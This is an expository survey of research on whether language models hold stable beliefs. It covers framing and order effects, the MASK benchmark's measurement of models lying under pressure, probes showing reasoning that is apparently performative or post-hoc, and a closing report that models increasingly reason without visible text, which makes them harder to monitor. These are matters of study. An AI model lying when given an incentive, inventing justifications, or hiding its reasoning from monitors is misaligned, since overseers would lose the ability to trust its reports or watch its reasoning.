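Krosnick and Alwin (1987) studied response-order effects, in which people answer a closed question differently when its options are reordered. Language models show these effects too. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) asked five small models to judge which of two replies better fitted a written set of values, then swapped the replies. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred whichever reply came first in 42% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku preferred whichever came second in 40%. When the models wrote a reflection on each reply before choosing, these figures fell to 24% and 26%. In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues used both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

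Larger models are also sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed the four options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. These changes often moved a model's answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers. A study that used only one format could therefore report that a model resembles one country more than another when a different format would reverse the result.

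Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a task that did not mention values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Switching between scales of four, five and six points had a small but statistically significant effect on five of the six dimensions. Some other changes to the task, such as asking for a written rationale before the rating, had much larger effects.

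### Wording and negation

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. It has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten versions of the opening question, which asked for the model's "opinion", "view", "thoughts" and so on. The temperature was zero, so any difference came from the wording. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

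Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by David Rozado in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across different questionnaires. A total over 62 statements can stay on the left even when many individual answers change. The evidence that GPT-3.5 leaned left was therefore better than the evidence for any claim about its view of sex outside marriage.

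Negating a statement should reverse the answer. Röttger and colleagues describe a test by Jochen Hartmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 still scored as left-libertarian on a negated version of the questionnaire, but much closer to the centre. A habit of agreeing with statements could produce that shift, because agreeing with a statement and agreeing with its negation move the score in opposite directions.

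A model can give very steady answers to the same question and still look inconsistent across different questions on the same topic. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, surveyed ten models on 20 topics, with 12 to 38 questions per topic, and asked every question five times. They scored reliability as 1 minus the average distance between pairs of repeated answers, where the distance between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" is 1. Four answers of "agree" and one of "disagree" would give 0.8. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest reliability, 0.99, but the lowest score, 0.36, on a measure of whether a model's answers to different questions about one topic lean the same way.

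However, a model that always answers "neutral" gets a perfect score on that second measure, and Llama 3.3 70B expressed the strongest opinions of the ten models. Kour and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a nuanced view may look inconsistent. For example, someone can support surrogacy and still think that surrogates should be free to keep the child.

When Kour and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, nine of the ten gave less steady answers, though their reliability scores never fell by more than 0.04. Reasoning had a mixed effect on the strength of opinions. On a scale from 0 (always neutral) to 1 (always extreme), GPT-4o rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

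### Forced choices and open answers

The Political Compass Test has no neutral option. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models and found that ten had used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers. They then tested ten models without such prompts. Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers, from a version of Mistral 7B, was only 76%. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, 63 contained arguments for both sides, and only six were outright refusals.

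More insistent prompts got some models to choose an option. One told the model that the user would be out of work unless it chose, and another added that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 81% of the time under such instructions, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Some earlier studies had described forcing as a way to reveal a model's underlying bias. Röttger and colleagues object that a position a model takes only when forced is poor evidence of its values.

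Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have preferences that it doesn't report when the option is available. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and concluded that it valued their lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced a preference, and again found a ranking. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

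This result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a deep-seated preference for some nationalities. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, because a company can train a model to say that all lives are equal without removing every tendency to favour one group. The forced answers may show how GPT-4o would break a tie if it had to act, but a test with real decisions would be better evidence.

Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral give their opinions in open text, such as a blog post or a podcast. They still told the models to take a clear stance, and used GPT-4 to classify the answers. Compared with the multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. The more likely cause is a habit of agreeing when given options, or of disagreeing when writing an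 opinion piece, rather than a change of political outlook. Some of the statements are left-wing and others right-wing, so a change of outlook would be unlikely to cause switches in only one direction. Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but response habits affect them too.

Models also answer differently when asked to describe their own outlook. Kour and colleagues found that models often placed themselves closer to the centre than their answers on specific topics did. In a survey by Chang and colleagues, Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight models. When the models judged one another's replies, Claude ranked third and Grok sixth.

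### Opinions and arguments from the user

A prompt can include a user's opinion as an assumption. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) used Wikipedia's sections on controversies to build about 115,000 pairs of prompts that take opposite sides. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why "you believe" that sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why "you believe" that they are a necessary part of development. An automated judge rates how far the two replies agree, from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100 (complete agreement). A pair scores 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses only one.

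Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-5 26 and DeepSeek-R1 13. Gupta and colleagues link Claude's high scores partly to its refusals, but refusals had little effect on the highest score, Claude 3.5 Haiku's 69. That model refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one prompt in 30%. Under the scoring rule, those pairs contributed about 30 points, so it must have averaged about 71 on the pairs where it refused neither.

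A low score is weak evidence that a model has no view. "Explain why you believe" can reasonably be read as a request for the best case for one side, and a debating coach who wrote both essays would score close to zero. The test measures whether a model accepts a belief that the user has attributed to it. Röttger and colleagues had thought that more thorough training might make later models more stable, but OpenAI's chat models did not improve on this test. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27, and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. This may be partly because newer models are better at doing what the prompt asks. *VAL-Bench* includes no models from 2026.

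Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, tested whether models keep their opinions when presented with arguments. They gave 12 fairly small open models the 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test. Each model answered with no role, then as a left-leaning person, then as a right-leaning one. They also presented every statement with an argument for it and an argument against it. They labelled an opinion "true" if it stayed the same and "pretending" if it changed.

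Their main result is that left-leaning models behaved consistently on 58% to 95% of the statements, and right-leaning models on 63% to 89%. The standard for consistency was low. A model passed on a statement if it defended one position in at least one of the three roles and never defended the opposite position in another, even if it gave way to arguments in the other two. With no role assigned, adding an argument changed about 52% of the left-leaning models' opinions and 42% of the right-leaning models' opinions.

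A person who hears a good argument may sincerely change their mind, so "pretending" is also too strong a word. Uncertainty seems to explain many of the changes better. Kabir and colleagues sampled several answers to each statement, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Opinions that later changed tended to have higher entropy, and the measure separated them from stable opinions with an AUROC of up to 0.78. An experimenter can therefore partly predict, before presenting any argument, which opinions will change.

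### Assigned roles

Chang and colleagues compared how much the role and the choice of model affect behaviour. They combined five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five roles: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations replied to a set of everyday scenarios and judged one another's replies for kindness. Each combination received a trust score, which gave more weight to judgments from combinations that scored well. The role accounted for 79% of the variance in these scores and the model for 21%.

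The split comes from the law of total variance. If T is the trust score and m is the model, then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | m)] + Var(E[T | m])

The last term, the 21%, is the variance between the models' average scores. The other term is the variance within each model as its role changes, which includes cases where a role affects one model differently from another. Suppose model A scores 1 in the neutral role and 3 in the empathetic one, while model B scores 3 and 1. Both models average 2, so all of the variance falls under the role term, even though the average score is also 2 in each role.

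The percentages also depend on the choice of roles. An instruction to be empathetic naturally affects ratings of kindness, and if the five roles had been more alike, the models would have accounted for a larger share. The experiment suggests that something about each model persists when its role changes, but it measured how kind other models rated the replies, so it is only indirect evidence about belief.

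A single answer often doesn't reveal that a model is playing a role. Kabir and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether the writers of political answers were sincere or pretending. It correctly classified 89% of the answers that left-leaning models wrote in the role of left-leaning people, but only 9% of those they wrote in the role of right-leaning people, so their pretence usually passed as sincere. Models imitate some other groups less well. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, and the models' answers were on average about six times as far from real people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With prompts optimized for the task, they were still about twice as far.

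### An incentive to say something else

In most of these experiments, a changed answer could mean that the model had no settled view or that it had changed its mind. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for another possibility, that a model has a view but states something else. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance by asking it to defend a client. For most kinds of example, the researchers also ask about the proposition in separate neutral prompts, where the only standing instruction is "You are a helpful assistant."

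In the lake example, the experimenter would ask the model three times, in neutral wording, whether Tanganyika is deeper than Malawi. Because this is a yes-or-no question, the experimenter adds two indirect questions, such as which lake needs the longer sounding line. A second model records which answer each reply supports, or neither if the reply is vague. If all five replies support Tanganyika, that answer is treated as the model's belief. If the model then writes in a resort brochure that Malawi is deeper, this counts as a lie, while avoiding the subject counts as evasion.

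If the neutral replies disagree, the test records "no belief", and nothing the model writes in the brochure can count as a lie. Even a model with a fairly strong tendency can be recorded this way, because five answers from a model that favours Tanganyika 90% of the time will often include one that disagrees. Such a strict rule is sensible in a test for lying, where the worse mistake is to report a lie when the model had no belief to contradict.

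Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13%, but a low rate is not always a sign of honesty. Its neutral answers were correct in only 23% of the examples, and it probably had few consistent beliefs to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often and that models trained with more computing power lied more. The link between computing power and lying was weaker but still present when they left out the cases with no belief.

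Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that introduce the false claim with "new evidence suggests", because these could change what the model believes, and its new answer would then be honest. They also avoided matters of opinion. Their method would work poorly for a question like whether voting should be compulsory, since the model's answers to neutral prompts might be inconsistent even without pressure.

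The test's main assumption is that a model's answer to a neutral question is what it believes. But a neutral question is still a framing, and the model may have learned to answer it as a helpful assistant would. The researchers checked their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had told the truth, and its replies matched their labels 84% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because the follow-up question also put no pressure on the model and would probably have drawn the same answer as the neutral prompts. The test's firmest result is that the model answers consistently when it has no reason to mislead and changes its answer when it does.

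### Comparing the spread of answers

A simple way to measure sensitivity to framing is to ask a question in several forms and compare the log-odds of the model's answers. In an invented example, an experimenter asks "Is Tanganyika deeper than Malawi?" and "Should voting be compulsory?", then varies the wording and the order of the options. The opposite wordings are "Is Malawi deeper than Tanganyika?" and "Should voting be voluntary?" Positive log-odds always favour Tanganyika or compulsory voting, so "yes" to an opposite wording counts as negative.

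| Framing | Lake question | Voting question |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, Yes listed first | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Opposite wording, Yes listed first | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Original wording, No listed first | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Opposite wording, No listed first | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.22 | 1.35 |

On the lake question, the model answers "Tanganyika" under all four framings, with a probability between 86% and 92%. The mean is more than nine times the spread. This stability supports the claim that the model has a belief-like disposition, at least for changes of this kind. It doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. It also doesn't show that the answer is true, since a popular myth could be equally stable.

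On the voting question, the model's probability of favouring compulsory voting is 87% in one framing and 17% in another, though the mean across framings corresponds to 51%. A steadily undecided model might give log-odds of 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0.2, which have the same mean of 0.05 but a spread of only 0.11. Reporting only the 51% would therefore miss the distinction Scherrer and colleagues draw between doubt and inconsistency.

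The voting answers also suggest that the spread comes from two biases, one towards the word "Yes" and one towards the option listed first. The model says yes to both "Should voting be compulsory?" and "Should voting be voluntary?", whichever option comes first. The log-odds of "Yes" average 1.25 over the four framings. They are 1.75 when Yes is listed first and 0.75 when it is second, so order shifts them by 0.5 either way. Together the two biases would produce a spread of √(1.25² + 0.5²) = 1.35, which is nearly all of the observed spread and leaves very little that could be a view about voting.

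On the lake question, the same calculation gives a slight tendency (0.2) to say no and no preference for either position. The model's habits have much less effect when it has a clear answer to give. An experimenter therefore can't use one question to measure the model's habit of agreeing and then subtract it from the answers to all the others.

Four framings are also very few. If they were a random sample of all the reasonable ways to ask, a 95% confidence interval for the average log-odds would run from about 1.7 to 2.5 for the lake question and from −2.4 to 2.5 for the voting question. The first interval is well above zero, while the second includes both strong support and strong opposition. But experimenters choose framings by hand, and a bias shared by all the framings will not show up in the spread.

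### When the answer ought to change

Answers should sometimes change with the wording, because rewording a question can change its meaning. Someone may say yes to "Should voting be compulsory?" and no to "Should the state fine pensioners who don't vote?" If the experimenter treats these as two versions of one question, a coherent opinion will look unstable. "Which would you save?" and "Do you have a preference?" also differ in meaning, so GPT-4o's answers to them are not strictly contradictory.

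The same objection applies to one of Khan and colleagues' tests. They told models to rate cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and found significant differences on three of the six cultural dimensions. They had expected these roles to agree about what makes a good letter, but a coach might reasonably value ambition that a manager would find off-putting. The objection is much less convincing for Röttger and colleagues' "thoughts" and "view", and it doesn't apply to the order of the options.

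Röttger and colleagues say that models are clearly much less stable than people, whose answers also vary with wording. But they did not try their ten versions of the question on people, which would help to separate the two kinds of sensitivity. If informed people treat two wordings as equivalent and the model does not, the wording has probably influenced the model in a way it shouldn't. If people's answers change too, the two wordings may mean different things, or people may have the same weakness.

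Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance, as many social scientists do. Researchers who list beforehand which changes to a question should not affect the answer cannot later dismiss an awkward result by saying that a change altered the question's meaning. Röttger and colleagues add that claims about a model's opinions should be local, meaning limited to the setting that produced them. For the voting question, an accurate local claim is that the model tends to say yes to both "compulsory" and "voluntary", whereas a figure of 51% support for compulsory voting would describe none of its answers.

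## Answers given before and after reasoning

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can change its answer to the same question. Suppose a model first says that there are fewer than 40 primes below 200, then writes out a count and says there are more. The count may have brought out a belief that the first answer misreported, as when someone says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then, after a moment's thought, remembers that it is Canberra. Or the model may have guessed at first and formed a belief only by counting. If the answer had stayed the same, the model might have settled on it from the start and written the reasoning only to defend it.

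To choose between these explanations, an experimenter needs to know what the model would have answered at each stage of its reasoning.

### Stopping a model partway

Forced answering means cutting off a model's reasoning at a chosen point and making it answer there. The experimenter first lets the model reason to the end and saves the text. She then gives it the question again with only the opening part of that text, followed by the marker that normally ends its reasoning and the first words of an answer, such as "The answer is". Whatever the model writes next is its answer at that point. She repeats this with longer and longer parts of the text to see how the answer develops.

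Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, do this after every sentence. If the reasoning has n sentences, they get a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, in which A₀ is the first-pass answer. They then look for the last point at which the answer changes:

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

If the answer never changes, they set t* to −1. In an invented example, a model might give these answers:

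| Reasoning so far | "Which lake is deeper?" | "How many primes are there below 200?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tanganyika | 50 |
| 1 sentence | Tanganyika | 25 |
| 2 sentences | Tanganyika | 46 |
| 3 sentences | Tanganyika | 45 |
| 4 sentences | Tanganyika | 46 |
| 5 sentences | Tanganyika | 46 |

For the lakes t* is −1, and for the primes it is 3. Brief changes like the one from 46 to 45 and back are common in real data. On multiple-choice and maths questions, Datta and colleagues found an average of one to six such flips per question, depending on the model and the task. They also analyse a smoothed record, in which a new answer counts only once it has held for several sentences in a row.

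The answer of 25 in the table is the number of primes below 100, so the model had probably got halfway through its count and reported the running total, not a conclusion about the primes below 200. Forced answering makes the model act at once, like Shah and Velleman's person who has to use a sum before checking it, so the method can't distinguish a hypothesis from a judgement.

### Probes, forced answers and a reader

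*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from its unfinished reasoning. The first was forced answering, the second was a probe that read the model's activations, and the third was a reader, a second language model given only the question and the text so far.

A linear probe like those described earlier, which read the activations at a single token, predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer only 32% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, and it was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, which suggests that the successful probe was reading information already in the activations and not solving the questions itself.

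The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed not to solve the question, not to treat discussion of an option as support for it, and to reply "N/A" unless the text favored one option. If the probe can predict the answer and the reader can't, the model's activations already contain information that the model has not yet put in writing. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided.

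They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux has 5,280 usable questions on 57 subjects, and most of the questions require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics that need graduate-level expertise and usually several steps of reasoning.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference by comparing how fast the accuracies rose during the reasoning. Their measure is close to zero when two methods improve at the same rate, and large when the reader is catching up with a method that was accurate from the start.

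| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the figure on hard questions is still about half the figure on easy ones. The reader's instruction to reply "N/A" when in doubt probably accounts for part of the gap on easy questions, but it can't explain the contrast, because the reader had the same instruction on both sets. The measure compares rates of improvement, not levels, so a probe that stayed ahead of the reader by a constant margin would score zero.

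The averages include different kinds of cases, as two of DeepSeek-R1's answers show. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe was over 90% confident of the eventual answer before the model had written a word, and its confidence stayed the same throughout, so the reasoning apparently changed nothing. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, the model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Then the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

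How easy a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe did little better than chance at the start of the reasoning, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the second half. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory. Forced answering also worked poorly on the smaller models, and for two of them its accuracy fell in the second half of the reasoning while the probe's rose. Cutting a model off puts it in a position it would not have reached by itself, which may cause some of the wrong forced answers.

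Phrases like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" are some evidence that a model is uncertain, but they don't show when its answer changed, or that it changed at all. According to the paper's abstract, these turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot, but the measured difference is smaller than that suggests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.0 turning points per hundred paragraphs when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5 in its other responses. The turning points also didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's reading.

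### How often reasoning changes the answer

Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages cover four very different tasks. The model kept the same answer throughout in 98% of cases where it had to choose a software tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions, and 19% of maths problems with a numerical answer. GPT-OSS 20B did so in 10% or less of the maths problems.

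Part of the contrast comes from the form of the questions. A model that guesses among four options will pick its eventual answer a quarter of the time, and will then seem to have known it all along. It will almost never guess a number like 46 by luck. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model already had a belief about the number of primes should therefore ask how many there are rather than whether there are more than 40.

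The title *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* claims more than these results can support. The researchers can identify the last change in an answer only from the complete record, because at the time further reasoning might still have changed it. A person who adds up a column of numbers a second time and gets 1,234 again has the same answer but a new reason to believe it. A model's later reasoning may be a similar check.

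Such checks don't seem to affect accuracy much, at least for Qwen3-4B. Datta and colleagues used a probe to predict when the model's answer had settled, and could stop it about 500 tokens early with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, which Boppana and colleagues regard as genuine, also ran longer than necessary. Stopping it once their probe's confidence reached 80% halved the number of tokens and preserved 97% of the accuracy. Even when a model needs to reason to reach an answer, its reasoning can include a lot of text that doesn't affect that answer.

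A forced answer also doesn't show how strongly the model prefers it. Zhang and colleagues address this by tracking δ, the log-odds of Yes against No, at each token. They count a model as committed at token t if it favours the answer it finally gives, δ has an absolute value of at least 2 (a probability of at least 88% for that answer), and the favoured answer doesn't change before the verdict. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple sums in a fixed format that delayed the verdict to the end.

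When asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, the model gave its verdict after 43 tokens on average but had committed to an answer 17 tokens earlier, about 26 tokens into its reply. When asked whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another, it gave its verdict after about 37 tokens but had committed 31 tokens earlier, only five or six tokens into its reply. On the evenness question, the model wrote some of its working before its preference was stable, so that part may not have been redundant even if the later text was.

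Commitment in this sense does not depend on the answer being correct. In eight cases the model committed to a wrong answer and then gave it. Zhang and colleagues also warn against testing for early commitment by having a model resume partway through its own reasoning at a temperature of zero. The model will reproduce the rest of the text word for word, so reaching the same answer again doesn't show that it had decided early.

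### Predicting the answer before reasoning starts

If a model reasons only to defend an answer it already has, a probe should be able to find that answer before the reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They asked five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

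The probe was very simple. For each kind of question, Cox and colleagues took the average activations at the colon before responses that ended in "yes", and subtracted the average before responses that ended in "no":

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in the direction w. On anachronisms and social questions, this score predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher in every model. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Reasoning also helped most on logic, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. On social questions, the same model scored 90% without reasoning and 89% with it. Like Boppana and colleagues' results, this suggests that models work out an answer in writing mainly when they can't produce it at once.

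The researchers then replaced the models' reasoning with three dots. The models usually kept their answers, and changed more than 20% of them in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task. When the replacement was reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake pointing to the opposite answer, the models changed 52–78% of their answers about anachronisms, a task on which the probe had predicted the answer almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasons can overturn it. This makes it more like a belief, since beliefs are supposed to respond to reasons, although here the models responded to bad ones.

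Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer by adding multiples of it to the activations while the model wrote its response, a method called steering. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The written reasoning sometimes stopped making sense. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

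None of those five models was a reasoning model. In GPT-OSS 20B, which is one, the probe was considerably less accurate on everything except anachronisms, and steering hardly ever changed the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first token of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the models would call a software tool or reply without one, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both test sets. The probe's accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end a little over 80% of the time, so in the remaining cases the model's tendency changed during the reasoning.

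Their abstract reports that steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test. At the strongest settings, the figures ranged from 11%, for making GLM-Z1-9B refrain from calling a tool on one test set, to 79%, for making it call one on the other. Steering with an unrelated direction of similar size reversed no decisions. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but under steering its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

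Two language models classified how the reasoning changed in 62 successful attempts, all from one test set, to steer Qwen3-4B into calling a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to justify the call. The reasoning therefore seems to defend a decision already made. But steering toward a tool call reversed 62% of decisions when Qwen3-4B reasoned and only 29% when it answered without reasoning. If the reasoning only justified the decision, it probably would not make the decision so much easier to change. However, the whole difference may arise because longer responses give steering more tokens to act on.

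### Why predicting an answer is not finding a belief

A probe that predicts a model's answer before the model reasons may have found a feature of the question or the model that usually leads to "yes", rather than a belief the model already holds. Similarly, a canvasser may be able to predict from people's addresses how they will vote in a referendum they haven't heard of. However accurate her predictions are, those people have no opinion on the referendum yet, only interests and habits of thought that will lead them to one.

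Suppose an experimenter asks a model a hundred questions of the form "Are there more than N primes below 200?", with N running from 1 to 100. The answer is yes up to 45 and no from 46. A probe that detected only whether N was fairly small would predict nearly all of a competent model's answers and have an AUROC close to 1, even if the model had to count to answer when N was 45. The high score would show that the model starts with a rough sense of size. Only the questions near the boundary would test whether it already knew the number of primes.

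Some of Cox and colleagues' questions may work in this way. The researchers found that the directions their probe used tended to represent general concepts, such as "impossible" in the case of anachronisms, rather than particular answers. A general concept may be enough to answer many of the questions. For example, one sentence has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and a model that represents this as impossible has already identified the anachronism. In a logic puzzle about the order of three books, however, a general impression of implausibility would fall well short of a belief about which book is leftmost.

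Steering shows that a direction affects the answer, but it has a similar limitation. Cox and colleagues steered the activations at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens. They acknowledge that this may partly have biased the choice of the final word rather than changed an earlier belief that led to the answer. The invented reasons also came from steered models, so they show that models can invent reasons, but not that they usually do so without steering.

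To show that a model already believed its answer, an experimenter still has to check that it gives the answer before reasoning, keeps it when she rewords the question and relies on it in other tasks. On the lake question, a capable model would probably pass these tests, and a probe would add little except a hint about where the model stores the information. On the voting question, a probe might well predict that the model will end up favouring compulsory voting, even though its first-pass answers vary with the order of the options. The experimenter would then have learned only where the model's reasoning tends to lead.

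### Reasoning several times from the same starting point

If a model's reasoning only reports a view the model already has, it should lead to the same view every time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this by having models reason repeatedly about the same case. They used 30 cases from each of three areas. The models had to consider how likely it was that a patient had chronic kidney disease, that a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or that one version of a social science experiment would produce a higher average result than another.

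Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out their reasoning about each case five separate times, without any instruction to name a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. With 30 cases in each area, this produced 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities per model in each area.

The probabilities for one case can differ for two reasons. The branches may lead to different views, or the answers within a branch may vary by chance. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between branches:

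ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Suppose the branches' average probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers within each branch do too. Both variances are 100, so the ICC is 0.5. If every branch had the same average, the ICC would be 0.

Smolin and Wilder found values of around 0.5, so about half of the variance lay between branches. All the branches for a case had the same weights and prompt, and differed only in the text the model happened to sample. A belief stored in the weights therefore can't explain why one branch judged a player more suspicious than another did. The model must have formed that part of its view while reasoning. Reasoning may account for more than half of the variance, because the standard wording of the probability question also told the model to reason before giving the number, which would add to the variation within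 branches.

The ICC does not measure the size of the disagreement. If a model gave probabilities between 98% and 99% for Tanganyika being deeper, half of that tiny variance might lie between branches, but it would still be absurd to say that the model formed its view of the lakes by reasoning. Smolin and Wilder chose cases with real uncertainty, where reasoning could change the answer more. "Should voting be compulsory?" is probably closer to their cases, since a branch may end up in favour if it begins with low turnout and against if it begins with fines for pensioners.

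In a second experiment, they checked whether a branch's view affected more than one answer. They took 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked 16 questions after each, three about probability and 13 about what to do. They inferred a single latent belief from the answers of one type and used it to predict the answers of the other. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers came from the same branch. For example, when its reasoning had led the model to suspect a player, it also tended to vote to eliminate that player. A newly formed belief should affect answers in this way, although this one belongs to the instance and disappears when the conversation ends.

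Answers from a different branch still predicted the model's decisions better than chance in most cases. Text sampled in a single branch can't explain what the branches have in common. The cause may be a prior belief in the weights, but it may equally be evidence in the prompt that affects every branch, such as a patient's age. To separate these, an experimenter could check the model's answers about kidney disease before giving it any patient's details.

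### When the first answer already involves reasoning

All of these comparisons treat the answer before any written reasoning as the starting point, as the stimulus test does. But an experimenter can only prevent a model from reasoning in text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning than earlier ones could. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for the models that the institute had tested before.

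An answer that never changes during the written reasoning may therefore still be new to the model. When a probe finds DeepSeek-R1's answer before the reasoning starts, the model may have inferred it in its layers while processing the prompt. The written reasoning could then have played no part in reaching the answer, even though the model had only just formed the belief. Boppana and colleagues make a good case that their easy questions mostly call for recall. But a model that can silently do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics could show the same unchanging answer on a question nobody had answered before.

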